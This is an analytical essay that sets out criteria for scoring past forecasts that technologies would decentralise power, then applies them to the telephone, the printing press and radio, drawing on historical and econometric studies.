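# Forecasts that new technologies would decentralise power, and how they turned out

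## What does it mean for a technology to decentralise power, and how can such a forecast be scored?

For centuries people have forecast that some new technology would move power from states, churches and large firms to ordinary people. They made this forecast about printing, radio, the personal computer, the internet, encryption and cryptocurrency, and they now make it about AI models that anyone can download and run. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), written before the internet reached the public, the political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out that the factory system, the car, the telephone, television, the space programme and nuclear power all had admirers who called them liberating or democratising.

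Other people predicted, often of the same technology, that it would concentrate power or leave its distribution unchanged. These counter-forecasts need scoring too, because scoring only the hopeful forecasts would show how often optimists are wrong but not whether pessimists do any better.

### Power, access and control

Winner devotes a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) to the word "decentralization", which he considers "one of the foggiest, most often abused concepts in political language". He offers questions instead of a definition. The first is which centre a speaker has in mind, such as a centre of coal production, budgeting or law-making. The others are how many such centres there are, where they are, how much power each has relative to the others, and how varied and lively they are. A system can be decentralised in one of these respects but not in another. A centre may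 be near someone and still be inaccessible to them. People may also want one part of a system dispersed and another concentrated, such as a policy that is set locally but enforced by a single national agency.

A technology decentralises power when it leaves states, churches and firms less able, relative to individuals and small groups, to direct other people by taxing or censoring them, setting the prices they pay, or shutting them out. Most of the forecasts concern this ability of large organisations. Winner defines power more broadly, as the ability of people or groups to accomplish their goals. His definition is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts too easy to satisfy, because nearly every useful tool helps its owner accomplish something.

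Access means being able to use a technology, while control means being able to decide how it works, who may use it and on what terms. An American household with a telephone in 1930 had access, but the telephone company and its regulators had control.

### Four claims that share one word

Forecasters who say a technology "decentralises" may mean that it is cheap to use, that its parts are physically scattered, that many suppliers compete to sell it, or that large organisations will be less able to direct people. Only the last is a claim about power. The other three may lead to the last, but this needs evidence.

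Forecasters most often use cheap access as a proxy for decentralised power. In 1924 Joseph K. Hart, a professor of education, wrote that electricity was a decentralising form of power because wires carried it to every small need of life, and that people working with it might feel "the thrill of control" again after a century of steam. Electricity did reach homes, but utilities generated it centrally and ran the grid, and Winner judges that the centralism of the steam age came to look modest by comparison. Similarly, individuals owned and drove cars, but three large firms came to dominate an industry that had begun with many independent makers.

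Scattered hardware can mislead in the same way. Winner imagines most American households heating their water with solar panels that General Electric makes and Sears distributes. Each house would no longer need the grid to heat its water, but it would still be buying from the same kind of corporation as before.

Counting suppliers works better, but it is not enough on its own. When Winner wrote, Exxon had about ten per cent of the American petroleum market. He thought it absurd to call the oil industry decentralised for that reason, since most of its producers were huge and centrally run. He would call the Chinese restaurant trade in Portland, Oregon, decentralised if no restaurant had more than ten per cent of the city's Chinese food sales, unless one person owned them all.

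### How a person can gain and lose at once

Suppose a technology raises a citizen's capability, such as the number of records they can search in a day, from 1 to 10, and a ministry's from 100 to 3,000.

| | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Ministry | 100 | 3,000 | 30 times |
| Ministry's capability for each unit of the citizen's | 100 | 300 | 3 times |

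The citizen has gained a great deal in absolute terms but has lost ground relative to the ministry, which used to be 100 times as capable and is now 300 times as capable. An individual gains relative power only when their capability grows by a larger factor than the organisation's, so here the ministry's capability would have had to end up below 1,000. Citizens who band together lose ground too. A thousand citizens acting as one had ten times the ministry's capability before, and have a little over three times afterwards.

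The ratio can miss gains in freedom, though. If a capability of 10 lets the citizen do something the ministry cannot prevent at any level of capability, such as sending a letter it cannot open, the citizen is freer despite falling further behind overall. So it matters whether a forecast is about winning contests with an organisation or escaping its reach.

Winner's essay describes a productive technology that shifted growers' relative positions. The mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but only large growers could justify its price of more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew substantially. Some later writers hold that this is the usual pattern because technology strengthens whatever its users were already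 able and inclined to do, a view known as amplification.

### Five tests and four verdicts

These distinctions lead to five questions that one can ask of any technology, from the printing press to a downloadable AI model.

1. Did it spread to ordinary people, beyond the rich and the technically skilled?
2. Could those people do with it what the forecaster promised?
3. Did individuals and small groups gain power relative to states? (A church counts as a state where it could censor and punish.)
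4. Did they gain power relative to firms?
5. Did the gain last about twenty years?

States and firms get separate tests because a technology can weaken one while strengthening the other, and because a state sometimes uses its power to restrain a firm. The twenty-year period is a judgement call, since it has to be long enough for organisations that lost power to respond and short enough that other causes have not outweighed the technology's effect.

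A forecast came true if people gained power relative to the organisations the forecaster had in mind and still held the gain about twenty years later. It came true in part if it covered both states and firms but people gained on only one of them, or if they made a real gain that faded. It failed if the technology never spread, never did what the forecaster promised, or did both without shifting relative power. A forecast is too vague to score if it identifies neither who would lose power nor anything an observer could look for. The same tests apply to counter-forecasts that a technology would centralise power, except that organisations must gain on people.

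The third way of failing is strict. Someone who predicted cheap calls and political liberation was wrong about power if only the cheap calls arrived. That seems right to me given what "power" means, but a reader who cares mostly about what people can do will find some of the verdicts harsh.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* scored, one by one, 100 technical forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in the 1960s. It judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, against 50% or less in every other field. The forecasts were mostly about whether some device or technique would exist, which is easier to foresee and to check than who ends up with power.

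### The telephone as a worked case

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT communications policy researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool collected forecasts of the telephone's social effects made between 1876 and the Second World War. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) applies his method to the internet and summarises his findings. Pool found both good and bad forecasts, and it was hard to pin down what distinguished the good forecasters. The best forecasts considered the market and the engineering together, which few forecasters did.

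Elon University's *1870s – 1940s*, a timeline of the telephone, draws on Pool to list hopes that the telephone would further democracy, help grassroots organisers, let people move out of the cities and bring world peace. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, expected a world telephone system to "join all the people of the earth into one brotherhood". Others in the list expected the telephone to help criminals or the police. Pool noticed that the forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone developers or law enforcement experts.

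Several well-placed people expected very little of the telephone. William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026). Others expected the telephone to be a one-way medium that would carry concerts and news from a central point to listeners at home. A telephone newspaper that worked this way opened in Hungary in 1893 and gained more than six thousand subscribers, but radio later made the idea obsolete.

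Others forecast that the telephone would concentrate power. *The Wire Devils* reproduces an 1888 cartoon in which the Bell spider has caught bankers, doctors and other early telephone users in its web. In *The Future of the Telephone*, a chapter of his 1910 history, Herbert Casson foresaw a single line of authority running from the local manager up through state and national companies to the federal government. He approved, because he thought a private company answerable to the public would obey the public better than a government department would.

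The telephone passes the first test, though slowly. Bell's system had nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 and 5.8 million in 1910. By 1926 the United States had more than 17 million, one for every seven people, according to NCpedia's *Consequences of the Telephone*. The telephone also passes the second test, at least for the basic promise of talking at a distance. Americans made fewer than 8 million calls a day in 1900 and 70 million in 1926.

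There is little evidence that telephone users gained power relative to the state. The federal government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines in 1918 and ran them for about a year, and wiretapping let the authorities listen to calls. The telephone made organising easier for officials as well as callers, and Pool's list of hopes includes no power that governments lost.

For a while, the answer to the fourth test was yes. Bell's original patents expired in 1893, and independent companies rushed into the market. A little over ten years later, *The Competitive Years* reports, Bell served 1,278,000 customers and the independents served more than 2 million, through exchanges that were on average less than half the size of Bell's. But Bell still owned all the long-distance lines, and Theodore Vail, who led AT&T, Bell's parent company, wanted "One System, One Policy". (Elon University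 dates AT&T's near monopoly to 1907, which is hard to reconcile with those customer counts.) After the First World War AT&T regained its hold on the industry, and in 1934 the government accepted it as a regulated monopoly. In 1981 AT&T had $138 billion in assets and 1.04 million employees, more of each than any other American corporation, according to *Telephomania* (2014).

So an observer could fairly have scored the telephone as a success against firms in 1905 but not in 1934. The durability test is meant to catch such reversals. *The Gilded Age Internet and the People's Telephone*, an essay on History News Network, adds that once small providers have gone, historians tend to write as if their defeat had been inevitable.

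| Forecast | Verdict | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The telephone has no commercial future (Orton) | Failed | 17 million American telephones by 1926 |
| It will further democracy | Too vague to score | Names no one who loses power and no sign to look for |
| It will bring world peace (Carty) | Failed | Two world wars |
| It will let people leave the cities | Came true in part | Activity dispersed, but offices also clustered |
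| Bell will ensnare its users (the 1888 cartoon) | Came true, after an interruption | AT&T's monopoly, until 1984 |
| Authority will run up to the federal government (Casson) | Came true | Federal regulation from 1934 |

People described the forecast about cities as one of decentralisation, but it had almost nothing to do with power. *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007) found that having more telephone lines per head was associated with more dispersed economic activity. The geographer Jean Gottmann, whom Moss (1998) quotes in *Technology and Cities*, saw a "dual impact": the telephone let offices move away from the operations they directed, and it also helped to gather offices in large concentrations. In both cases the head office still directed the operations. Calhoun makes the same point about computers in *Computer Technology, Large-Scale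 Social Integration, and the Local Community*, arguing that they may scatter the population while greatly increasing the capacity for central control.

Regulation is the hardest case to score. State commissions set the rates that telephone companies could charge, and in 1984 an antitrust suit by the Justice Department ended with AT&T giving up its local companies. Someone who trusts elected government could say that the public gained power over AT&T through its representatives, much as Casson had hoped. But under the five tests this counts as one large organisation restraining another, and the telephone itself had not given callers any say over the company that ran it.

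## Did printing free ordinary people from church and crown?

Some of the hopes for the telephone were too vague to score, but the two best-known forecasts about printing were at least specific about who would lose power. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, when the Catholic Church had a near monopoly on religion in western Europe and kings and territorial lords ruled most people there. Over the next three and a half centuries, writers came to expect the press to weaken both the Church and these rulers.

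### What the forecasters expected

*A Description of the Famous Kingdome of Macaria* (1641) predicts that printing will spread knowledge until "the common people, knowing their own rights and liberties" no longer let anyone govern them "by way of oppression". It is a fifteen-page dialogue in which a traveller tells a scholar about an ideal kingdom. Samuel Hartlib published it in London with a dedication to Parliament, and scholars now attribute it to Gabriel Plattes.

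The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet argued in *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* (1795) that priests and kings would have joined forces to suppress printing from the start if they had foreseen that it would "unmask the priests and dethrone the kings". His main reason was that a censor could wipe out a manuscript work by destroying a few copies, but a printer could multiply a book overnight, so censors would have to be vigilant everywhere and all the time. Controlling the schools would not help either, he argued, because people could teach themselves from books in private. He thought one free corner of the earth with a press would be enough to keep the truth in circulation.

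Condorcet was looking back over about 350 years as well as forward. He already knew that half of Germany had broken with Rome and that France had abolished its monarchy, so much of his case explains past events and deserves less credit than a prediction would. He did predict that no despot could ever again shut out the truth. He also noticed, though his slogan leaves it out, that the German princes who backed the Protestant reformers favoured "opinions that would increase their power and wealth".

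### Did presses turn cities Protestant?

The Reformation, which began when Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of the Church in 1517, is the obvious place to look for an effect of printing. Luther's 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies by 1520. Pamphlets of about eight pages were cheap and easy to hide, and people read them aloud to those who could not read. But the towns that welcomed Luther might have done so without a press, and some historians have called the idea that printing produced the Reformation ridiculous.

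The economist Jared Rubin (2014) tested the link between printing and Protestantism in *Printing and Protestants*. For cities in central and western Europe with a known population by 1500, he recorded whether each had a press by that year and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. An earlier working version with the same title (Rubin, 2011) describes the method in detail.

Rubin found that cities with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, after adjusting for city size, bishops, universities, trade links, region and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. He found no clear difference for 1530. In a simple comparison without these adjustments, cities with presses were somewhat less likely to become Protestant. Rubin attributes this to size, because larger cities were more likely to have a press but, other things being equal,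 less likely to adopt the Reformation.

But adjustments can only account for things someone has measured, and nobody has good figures for how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a city's chance of getting a press but has no other connection to its religion. Cities nearer Mainz were more likely to get presses early because the first printers elsewhere were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and the mix of metals needed to cast type remained a trade secret.

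As an invented example, suppose that 60% of cities near Mainz have a press and 20% of distant ones do, and that 45% of the nearby cities become Protestant, against 25% of the distant ones. If distance affects religion only through presses, the 40-point difference in presses produced the 20-point difference in religion, so having a press raises a city's chance of turning Protestant by 50 points. But if half of the religious difference came from something else about being near Mainz, the true effect would be 25 points.

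Rubin's working version put the effect of an early press on a city's likelihood of being Protestant at 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published article reports that cities with a press by 1500 were at minimum 29 points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. These figures are well above the 11 points from the adjusted comparison. Rubin thinks the gap most likely arose because the Church was one of the printers' largest early customers. It ordered indulgences (the certificates of remission that Luther attacked), ordinances and service books, so presses tended to go to places where its influence was strong and the Reformation was slower to take hold. He thinks the effect shrank over the century because early presses helped the Reformation to spread, while politics, the arrival of presses elsewhere and the Catholic Church's campaign to win back territory did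 more to determine where it lasted.

Using distance from Mainz to estimate the effects of printing requires assuming that distance mattered only through presses, and this is the method's weak point. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, took an existing analysis in which German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600, and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places. Distance still predicted Protestantism for 24 of them. The places included Rome, Vienna (the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs) and Karl Marx's birthplace. Nearby cities tended to share a religion, so distance from almost anywhere picked up some of the pattern. Zhao then simulated a country in which an outcome spread from one random point. Distance from a different random point was a statistically significant predictor of the outcome in about 94% of 100,000 trials.

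Most of these tests concern Wittenberg, but Zhao argues that the problem extends to Mainz. Presses had reached more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries by 1480, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have determined which cities had one in 1500. Rubin can partly answer this, because he had already allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich and found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or were self-governing. Zhao's simulations also show that the problem eases when an analysis includes the true centre, but Protestantism had several centres and nobody can be sure an analysis includes them all.

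So the 29-point figure is shaky, and the 11 points from the simpler analysis may be too low or too high. Printing still probably mattered. Historians estimate that printers produced some ten million copies of pamphlets between 1518 and 1530, and Zhao found that Luther's titles usually crossed the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered most of Germany, within a year. That speed partly weakens Rubin's argument. If pamphlets reached nearly every city, having a local press may have made less difference to what people knew, and the choice of religion may have depended more on who governed the city.

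### Who gained when the Church lost

Ordinary Protestants did gain some freedom from the clergy. Luther taught that salvation came through faith alone and cut the sacraments, the rites that only priests could perform, from seven to two. Believers no longer had to pay for much of what the Church had sold them. They could also read the Bible in their own language, or hear it read.

The Church's property passed to other owners. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, collected the location, founding date and closing date of 3,094 monasteries in the German lands, and counted how many were open within 25 kilometres of each town in each year. These counts were steady until 1517. By 1600 they had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose lords became Protestant, and by much less around towns whose lords stayed Catholic.

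Lords enriched themselves from this property in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories that Cantoni and colleagues examined. Theologians had first proposed spending the money on pastors, schools and the poor, and in the Electorate of Saxony some of it did support orphans and the poor. But the ruler of Hesse took 40% of the monastic wealth in his territory, and by 1565 monastery lands gave him revenue equal to about a seventh of the state's total. In the small lordship of Ruppin, the ruler's share of the land rose from 21% to 39% over the century. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer residence for himself and another into a house for his brother.

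The economists attribute this to rulers' stronger bargaining position with the churches. Rulers had long given the Church land, tax exemptions and political privileges in return for its endorsement. Once a rival church also needed protection, they could demand the same endorsement while giving less. Cantoni and colleagues found effects in two other sets of records. Degree and career records show graduates of Protestant universities moving from Church posts towards secular ones, especially administration. Building records from more than 2,000 towns show construction shifting from churches to palaces and government offices. Protestant and Catholic areas had followed similar trends before 1517, which makes it less likely that these changes were already under way in Protestant areas.

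This is good evidence about the Reformation, but it does not measure the effect of printing. If the press contributed a modest share of the Reformation, it contributed only that share of the lords' gains. Still, it is hard to count the episode as decentralisation, because the Church lost much of its ability to direct people and territorial rulers gained a good deal of what it lost. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg confirmed that a territory's ruler would choose its religion, so for many Germans religious authority had passed from a distant Church to a nearby ruler who also taxed them.

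### How England's rulers controlled the press

Condorcet had assumed that rulers would have to stamp out printing to be safe from it. The English Crown instead let a group of printers profit from helping to control it, an early case of a state turning a new technology to its own use. In 1557 it chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, and with few exceptions only the Company's members could print. The Company's officers hunted down illegal presses, which competed with its members. Approved censors read books before publication, and the royal court of Star Chamber punished offenders.

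The Crown also granted exclusive rights to print particular kinds of book, including law books. Richard Atkins, petitioning after the monarchy returned in 1660, complained that he had spent more than £1,000 in the courts defending the king's grant for printing the common law. *Macaria* expressed the hope that people would learn their rights from print, but a royal monopoly covered the books that set those rights out.

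In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber and censorship collapsed. *Macaria* appeared a few months later, and for a while its forecast seemed to be coming true. The historian Christopher Hill describes the period in *The printing explosion 1640-1660* (republished 2026). George Thomason, a bookseller who tried to buy a copy of everything published, made 22 purchases in 1640 and more than 2,000 in 1642. There were no legal English newspapers before 1640, but by 1645 Thomason's collection included 722, presumably counting issues rather than titles. Most of the 20,000 or so books and pamphlets published by 1660 were by people whom scholars considered illiterate because they had little Latin or Greek. Several of Sir Edward Coke's legal works came out only after censorship had collapsed, and people said that John Lilburne, a leader of the democratic Leveller movement, carried the Bible in one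 hand and Coke in the other.

That is close to the mechanism in *Macaria*, but the last step did not follow. The Levellers knew their rights and printed them, but the army's commanders still crushed the movement in 1649. Another Leveller, William Walwyn, had complained of a different difficulty in 1643. The English now had the Bible in their own language, he wrote, but they still learned to distrust their own understanding of it and went to a university man for an interpretation, much as their ancestors had gone to a friar. The clergy still had most of the say over what the text meant.

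Parliament also censored the press. Under its licensing order of June 1643, a book could be printed only after an official licenser had approved it and the Stationers' Company had entered it in its register. The Company regained its power to search for and seize unlicensed presses. John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet whose title page named no printer. He objected that licensing let a few men decide what everyone else could judge for themselves. Dobranski points out in *Principle and Politics* that Milton treated deciding what is true and deciding what may be printed as the same question. But Milton did not extend the liberty he wanted to Catholic books, and Parliament kept its order.

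Enforcement was patchy until the monarchy returned and the Licensing Act of 1662 restored much of the old system. The Act remained in force, with a gap of several years, until Parliament let it lapse for good in 1695. After that, books no longer needed advance approval from a government or Church official, although the state could still prosecute an author afterwards. Printers in 1695 used much the same wooden hand press as printers in 1637, so the technology alone would not have produced this change without the change in the law.

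Hill notes that after licensing ended in 1695, publishers themselves turned down books they thought dangerously radical. They printed Milton but not the Levellers, nor the Diggers, who had wanted to hold land in common.

About 240 years passed between Gutenberg's Bible and the end of press licensing in England, but this delay does not refute Condorcet's point about one free corner. Hill cites the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who thought that modern science survived the repressive later seventeenth century only because presses were free in England and the Netherlands. But free presses in Amsterdam could preserve ideas without giving readers in Paris any power over their king.

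### The five tests

The German and English cases give different answers, so the table scores them separately.

| Test | German lands from 1517 | England from 1641 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes, often through reading aloud | Yes, about 1,000 titles a year |
| Capability | Yes, people could read or hear Scripture and criticism of the Church | Yes, people without degrees could also publish |
| Power relative to states | Gained on the Church, but lords gained too | Gained in the 1640s |
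| Power relative to firms | Little sign of a gain | Little, since the Stationers and later the publishers chose what to print |
| Durability after about twenty years | The break with Rome mostly lasted | No, licensing was back by 1662 |

The forecast in *Macaria* came true in part, because the English made a real gain that faded. Its defenders could fairly object that this verdict depends on the starting date. The king and the censors returned within about twenty years of 1641, but the freedom from licensing that began in 1695 lasted. Hill thinks that the years of open discussion left habits that the Restoration could not erase, and if he is right, judging the forecast from 1641 is too harsh. But the forecast was about oppression, and most English people still had no vote after licensing ended.

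Condorcet's forecast also came true in part. Printing helped people in Protestant lands throw off the authority of Catholic priests, though not of all clergy, and censors never managed to destroy every copy of the books they banned. The decline of kings is harder to credit to printing. By 1815, twenty years after the *Sketch* appeared, Napoleon had reimposed censorship in France and the Bourbon monarchy was back on the throne. Monarchs across Europe lost power over the following century, but by then Europe also had railways, factories, mass armies and socialist parties, and no one can separate out the part that printing played.

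## Did radio give everyone a voice?

By the early 1920s a radio speaker could reach thousands of homes at once, including those of people who could not read. But two nearby stations on the same wavelength interfered with each other, whereas any number of printers could work in the same town once press licensing ended. Someone therefore had to decide who could broadcast, and the forecasters of the 1920s disagreed about how much that mattered.

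### Two forecasts in one magazine

*Radio as a Revolutionist*, a 1922 editorial in the American weekly The Nation, appeared when broadcasting was only a year or two old. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, had estimated that between 600,000 and a million amateurs already owned receiving sets. The editorial liked the idea of people in lonely places listening to Broadway, but asked "Will it be possible for any man to think for himself" when the favourite speakers of those who controlled the stations reached every home night after night. It conceded that this might only be the worry of an older generation.

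The Nation later printed a much more hopeful view, *The Freedom of the Air*. The magazine's website attributes it to "the head of RCA", the Radio Corporation of America, but gives no name or date. Its figures of more than 500 stations and about 10 million listeners suggest it dates from 1924. The writer was probably David Sarnoff, although he was not formally RCA's head. RCA's *Why America Leads in Radio* (1924) lists James Harbord as president, and *Radio Broadcast* (1925), a magazine for radio enthusiasts, lists Sarnoff as vice-president and general manager.

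The RCA article argued that no single interest could ever monopolise broadcasting, because there were "no gateways in the air to bar the human voice". It described censorship and over-regulation as the real danger. It also argued that the industry should provide "an untrammeled forum in the air" at its own expense, because a receiver is useless without programmes, and that public opinion should decide who was fit to speak.

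The article was answering a common complaint about monopoly. Radio Age's *Is Broadcasting Monopoly Possible?* (1924) pointed out that AT&T could refuse other stations the use of its wires, which they needed to relay a distant speech. This gave AT&T power over other stations even if nobody controlled access to the air. Only AT&T's three stations had carried President Coolidge's address on Washington's Birthday that year, and listeners farther west complained.

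Sarnoff's own plans also relied on a few broadcasters. In a June 1922 letter, he wrote that the solution to the broadcasting problem lay "along national rather than local lines" (Sarnoff 1922, *National Broadcasting Envisaged*). Radio Broadcast reports that in October 1924 he suggested licensing several very powerful stations to cover large areas of the country.

### Was one-way radio a choice?

The 1922 editorial mentioned that amateurs wanted to send messages as well as receive them, but only as a cause of interference. The RCA article pictured educators and statesmen at the microphone. In a 1932 speech, which Ströhl describes in *There was nothing to say*, the German playwright Bertolt Brecht argued for two-way radio. He complained that radio only distributed material to listeners, and wanted it to "let the listener speak as well as hear". He thought the obstacle was social, and told anyone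 who called his proposal utopian to consider why it was. Nobody had asked for radio, he argued, so its makers had to find a use for it, and they filled it with substitutes for the theatre, the concert hall and the newspaper.

Brecht was partly right, since radio equipment allowed amateurs to send as well as receive. But when stations broadcast to a large audience, most people will listen most of the time, however society is organised. Suppose a city of a million people has 20 stations, each on the air for 16 hours a day. Their combined 19,200 minutes would give each resident a little over one second a day. A society can choose how to allot the turns, for instance by lottery, by elected boards or by letting station owners decide. Ströhl notes that Brecht never explained how his version of radio would work, and that it seemed to need a better society before it could help to create one.

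The RCA article had treated the air as limitless, but broadcasters came to accept that airtime was scarce. William Paley, who ran the CBS network, defended its political neutrality in *The American System of Broadcasting* by arguing that there could be any number of publications, while the number of broadcasters was "rigidly limited for physical reasons".

### How American radio closed

At first it was fairly easy to get on the air. Universities, churches, newspapers and department stores all opened stations in 1922. The Commerce Department assigned wavelengths and hours, but a station owned by the manufacturer Zenith ignored its assignment, and the resulting court case showed that the department could not enforce its assignments. From July 1926, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*, it was clear that the department had no authority to allocate frequencies,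 withhold licences or limit a station's power or hours.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927*, the law assumed that the public owned the airwaves and that individuals could use them under licences granted in the public interest. It also required stations to give political candidates equal opportunities. A new Federal Radio Commission had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, about eight to each.

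The Commission sorted stations into classes, listed in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Radio Commission*. Some had to use low power and share a frequency, and others could broadcast only by day. A favoured group got clear channels, which gave each station its own frequency and let it use high power. Many listeners wanted fewer stations because interference spoiled their reception. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* argued that about 300 would amply serve the public and asked Congress to forbid any more.

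College stations did badly under this system. Education by Radio (1932), a bulletin that campaigned for them, complained that the Commission gave them worse and worse frequencies and then asked them to share their hours with commercial broadcasters. This account is partisan, but it fits the classes the Commission had created. So the RCA article was right that regulation would limit who could speak, but it did not predict that regulation would help large broadcasters, including RCA.

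Networks further concentrated control of radio. RCA's subsidiary NBC took over AT&T's network in 1926, and CBS began operating in 1927. A network linked stations by wire, supplied them with programmes and sold the combined audience to advertisers. Stations had good reason to join because few could afford to make comparable programmes themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, acknowledged these benefits when it investigated the networks.

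The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) gives figures for the end of 1938. The last two columns cover only the 475 stations with unlimited broadcasting hours.

| | Commercial stations | With unlimited hours | Night-time power, in watts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a national network | 341 | 297 | 1,829,350 |
| Unaffiliated | 319 | 178 | 40,050 |
| Total | 660 | 475 | 1,869,400 |

Just over half of the stations belonged to a network, but they had 97.9% of the night-time power. The average network station with unlimited hours used about 6,200 watts at night and the average unaffiliated one 225. NBC and CBS affiliates alone had more than 85% of the power. The number of stations, which the RCA article had counted, was therefore a very poor measure of who could reach the public. Income was also unequal. The 310 stations that the FCC counted as unaffiliated over the year as a whole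 together lost $149,107 in 1938, while NBC and CBS, with the 23 stations they owned or operated, earned about half of the industry's $18.9 million operating income.

The networks held on to stations through their contracts. A standard NBC or CBS contract bound the station for five years but the network for only one, and stopped the station from carrying another national network's programmes. CBS also had an option on all of a station's time for sponsored programmes. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described how these contracts kept thousands of people from hearing baseball's World Series in 1939. A smaller network, Mutual, had won the exclusive right to broadcast the games and offered them to NBC and CBS affiliates in towns that had no other station, but NBC and CBS invoked their contracts. Mutual also had restrictive terms, which prevented a station near Buffalo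 from carrying a discussion programme that Mutual's affiliates there had turned down.

In 1941 the FCC banned exclusive affiliation with a network and cut the maximum length of affiliation contracts to two years. The Supreme Court upheld the rules two years later. They gave station owners more freedom from the networks, but listeners could still influence who spoke only by switching stations. The legal scholar Tim Wu sees this shift from open experiment to dominance by a few large firms as a recurring cycle in communications.

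### The same transmitters under two governments

The German state was involved in radio from the start. The postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924, and from 1926 a regulation kept politics off the air. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first parliamentary democracy, began broadcasting political programmes that favoured its own side and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. In the second half of 1932 it put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took over a broadcasting system that his opponents had already centralised. He had never spoken on the radio before becoming chancellor, but he spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

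Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this reversal to measure radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They calculated the signal strength in more than 900 districts from the position, frequency and power of each transmitter. They then tested whether the Nazi vote rose faster or more slowly where the signal was stronger, after adjusting for region, population, distance to a large city, occupations, religion and earlier voting.

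| Election | Who controlled political broadcasts | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio reduced the Nazi vote share by about 4.1 percentage points in 1930 and raised it by about 2.9 in 1933. The 1933 gain was roughly a quarter of the party's total increase between November 1932 and March 1933. Adena and colleagues suggest the gain was not larger because the campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

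Transmitters stood in or near big cities, so places near them may have differed in other ways, as with Rubin's use of distance from Mainz. Such differences are a less likely explanation here because the effect changed sign. A fixed difference between districts would have had to hurt the Nazis in 1930 and help them in 1933, although signals barely changed in the final months. Signal strength also had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The arrests and street violence of early 1933 remain a problem, because they coincided with the new broadcasts and could have been worse in some places than others. The estimates for a Germany without radio are also extrapolations, since even the district with the fewest subscriptions had more than four per hundred households.

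The Nazis then set about getting a radio into every home while concentrating control of broadcasting. In August 1933, after Brecht had fled the country, they unveiled the *Volksempfänger*, or people's receiver, a cheap set that the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, had commissioned. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938. The government prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations.

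The broadcasts did not persuade everyone. Adena and colleagues used two measures of how far ordinary people joined in persecution: deportations of Jews before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbours, and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, both were higher where the radio signal was stronger, but the effect depended on local history. In cities where a Jewish community had lived in the fourteenth century without suffering a pogrom during the Black Death, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. This is close to the amplification view, since propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards its message. It also counts against the bleakest reading of the 1922 editorial, because some listeners did think for themselves.

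### Rwanda and the broadcasts from abroad

RTLM, a Rwandan station founded by Hutu extremists in 1993, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the genocide of 1994. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compared villages that could receive it with villages where hills blocked the signal, and used prosecutions to measure how many people took part. It attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the broadcasts.

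Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that people who can receive a station do not necessarily listen to it, and that other researchers have struggled to find a strong link between RTLM and the violence. When he tested the model on villages it had not been fitted to, adding radio reception did not improve its predictions of violence. The 10% figure is therefore less secure than the German estimates, which Adena and colleagues could check against subscription records. RTLM also shows a limit of Brecht's remedy, because listeners could speak on its call-in shows but extremists still controlled the station.

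Radio could also cross borders, as Condorcet expected books from one free corner of the earth to do. Danning summarises several attempts to measure the effect. Gagliarducci and colleagues used sunspots' disruption of the BBC's signal to study its influence in Italy, and found that resistance activity late in the Second World War varied with how well people could receive the broadcasts. Crabtree and colleagues found no association between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalists, so foreign broadcasts did not always promote freedom.

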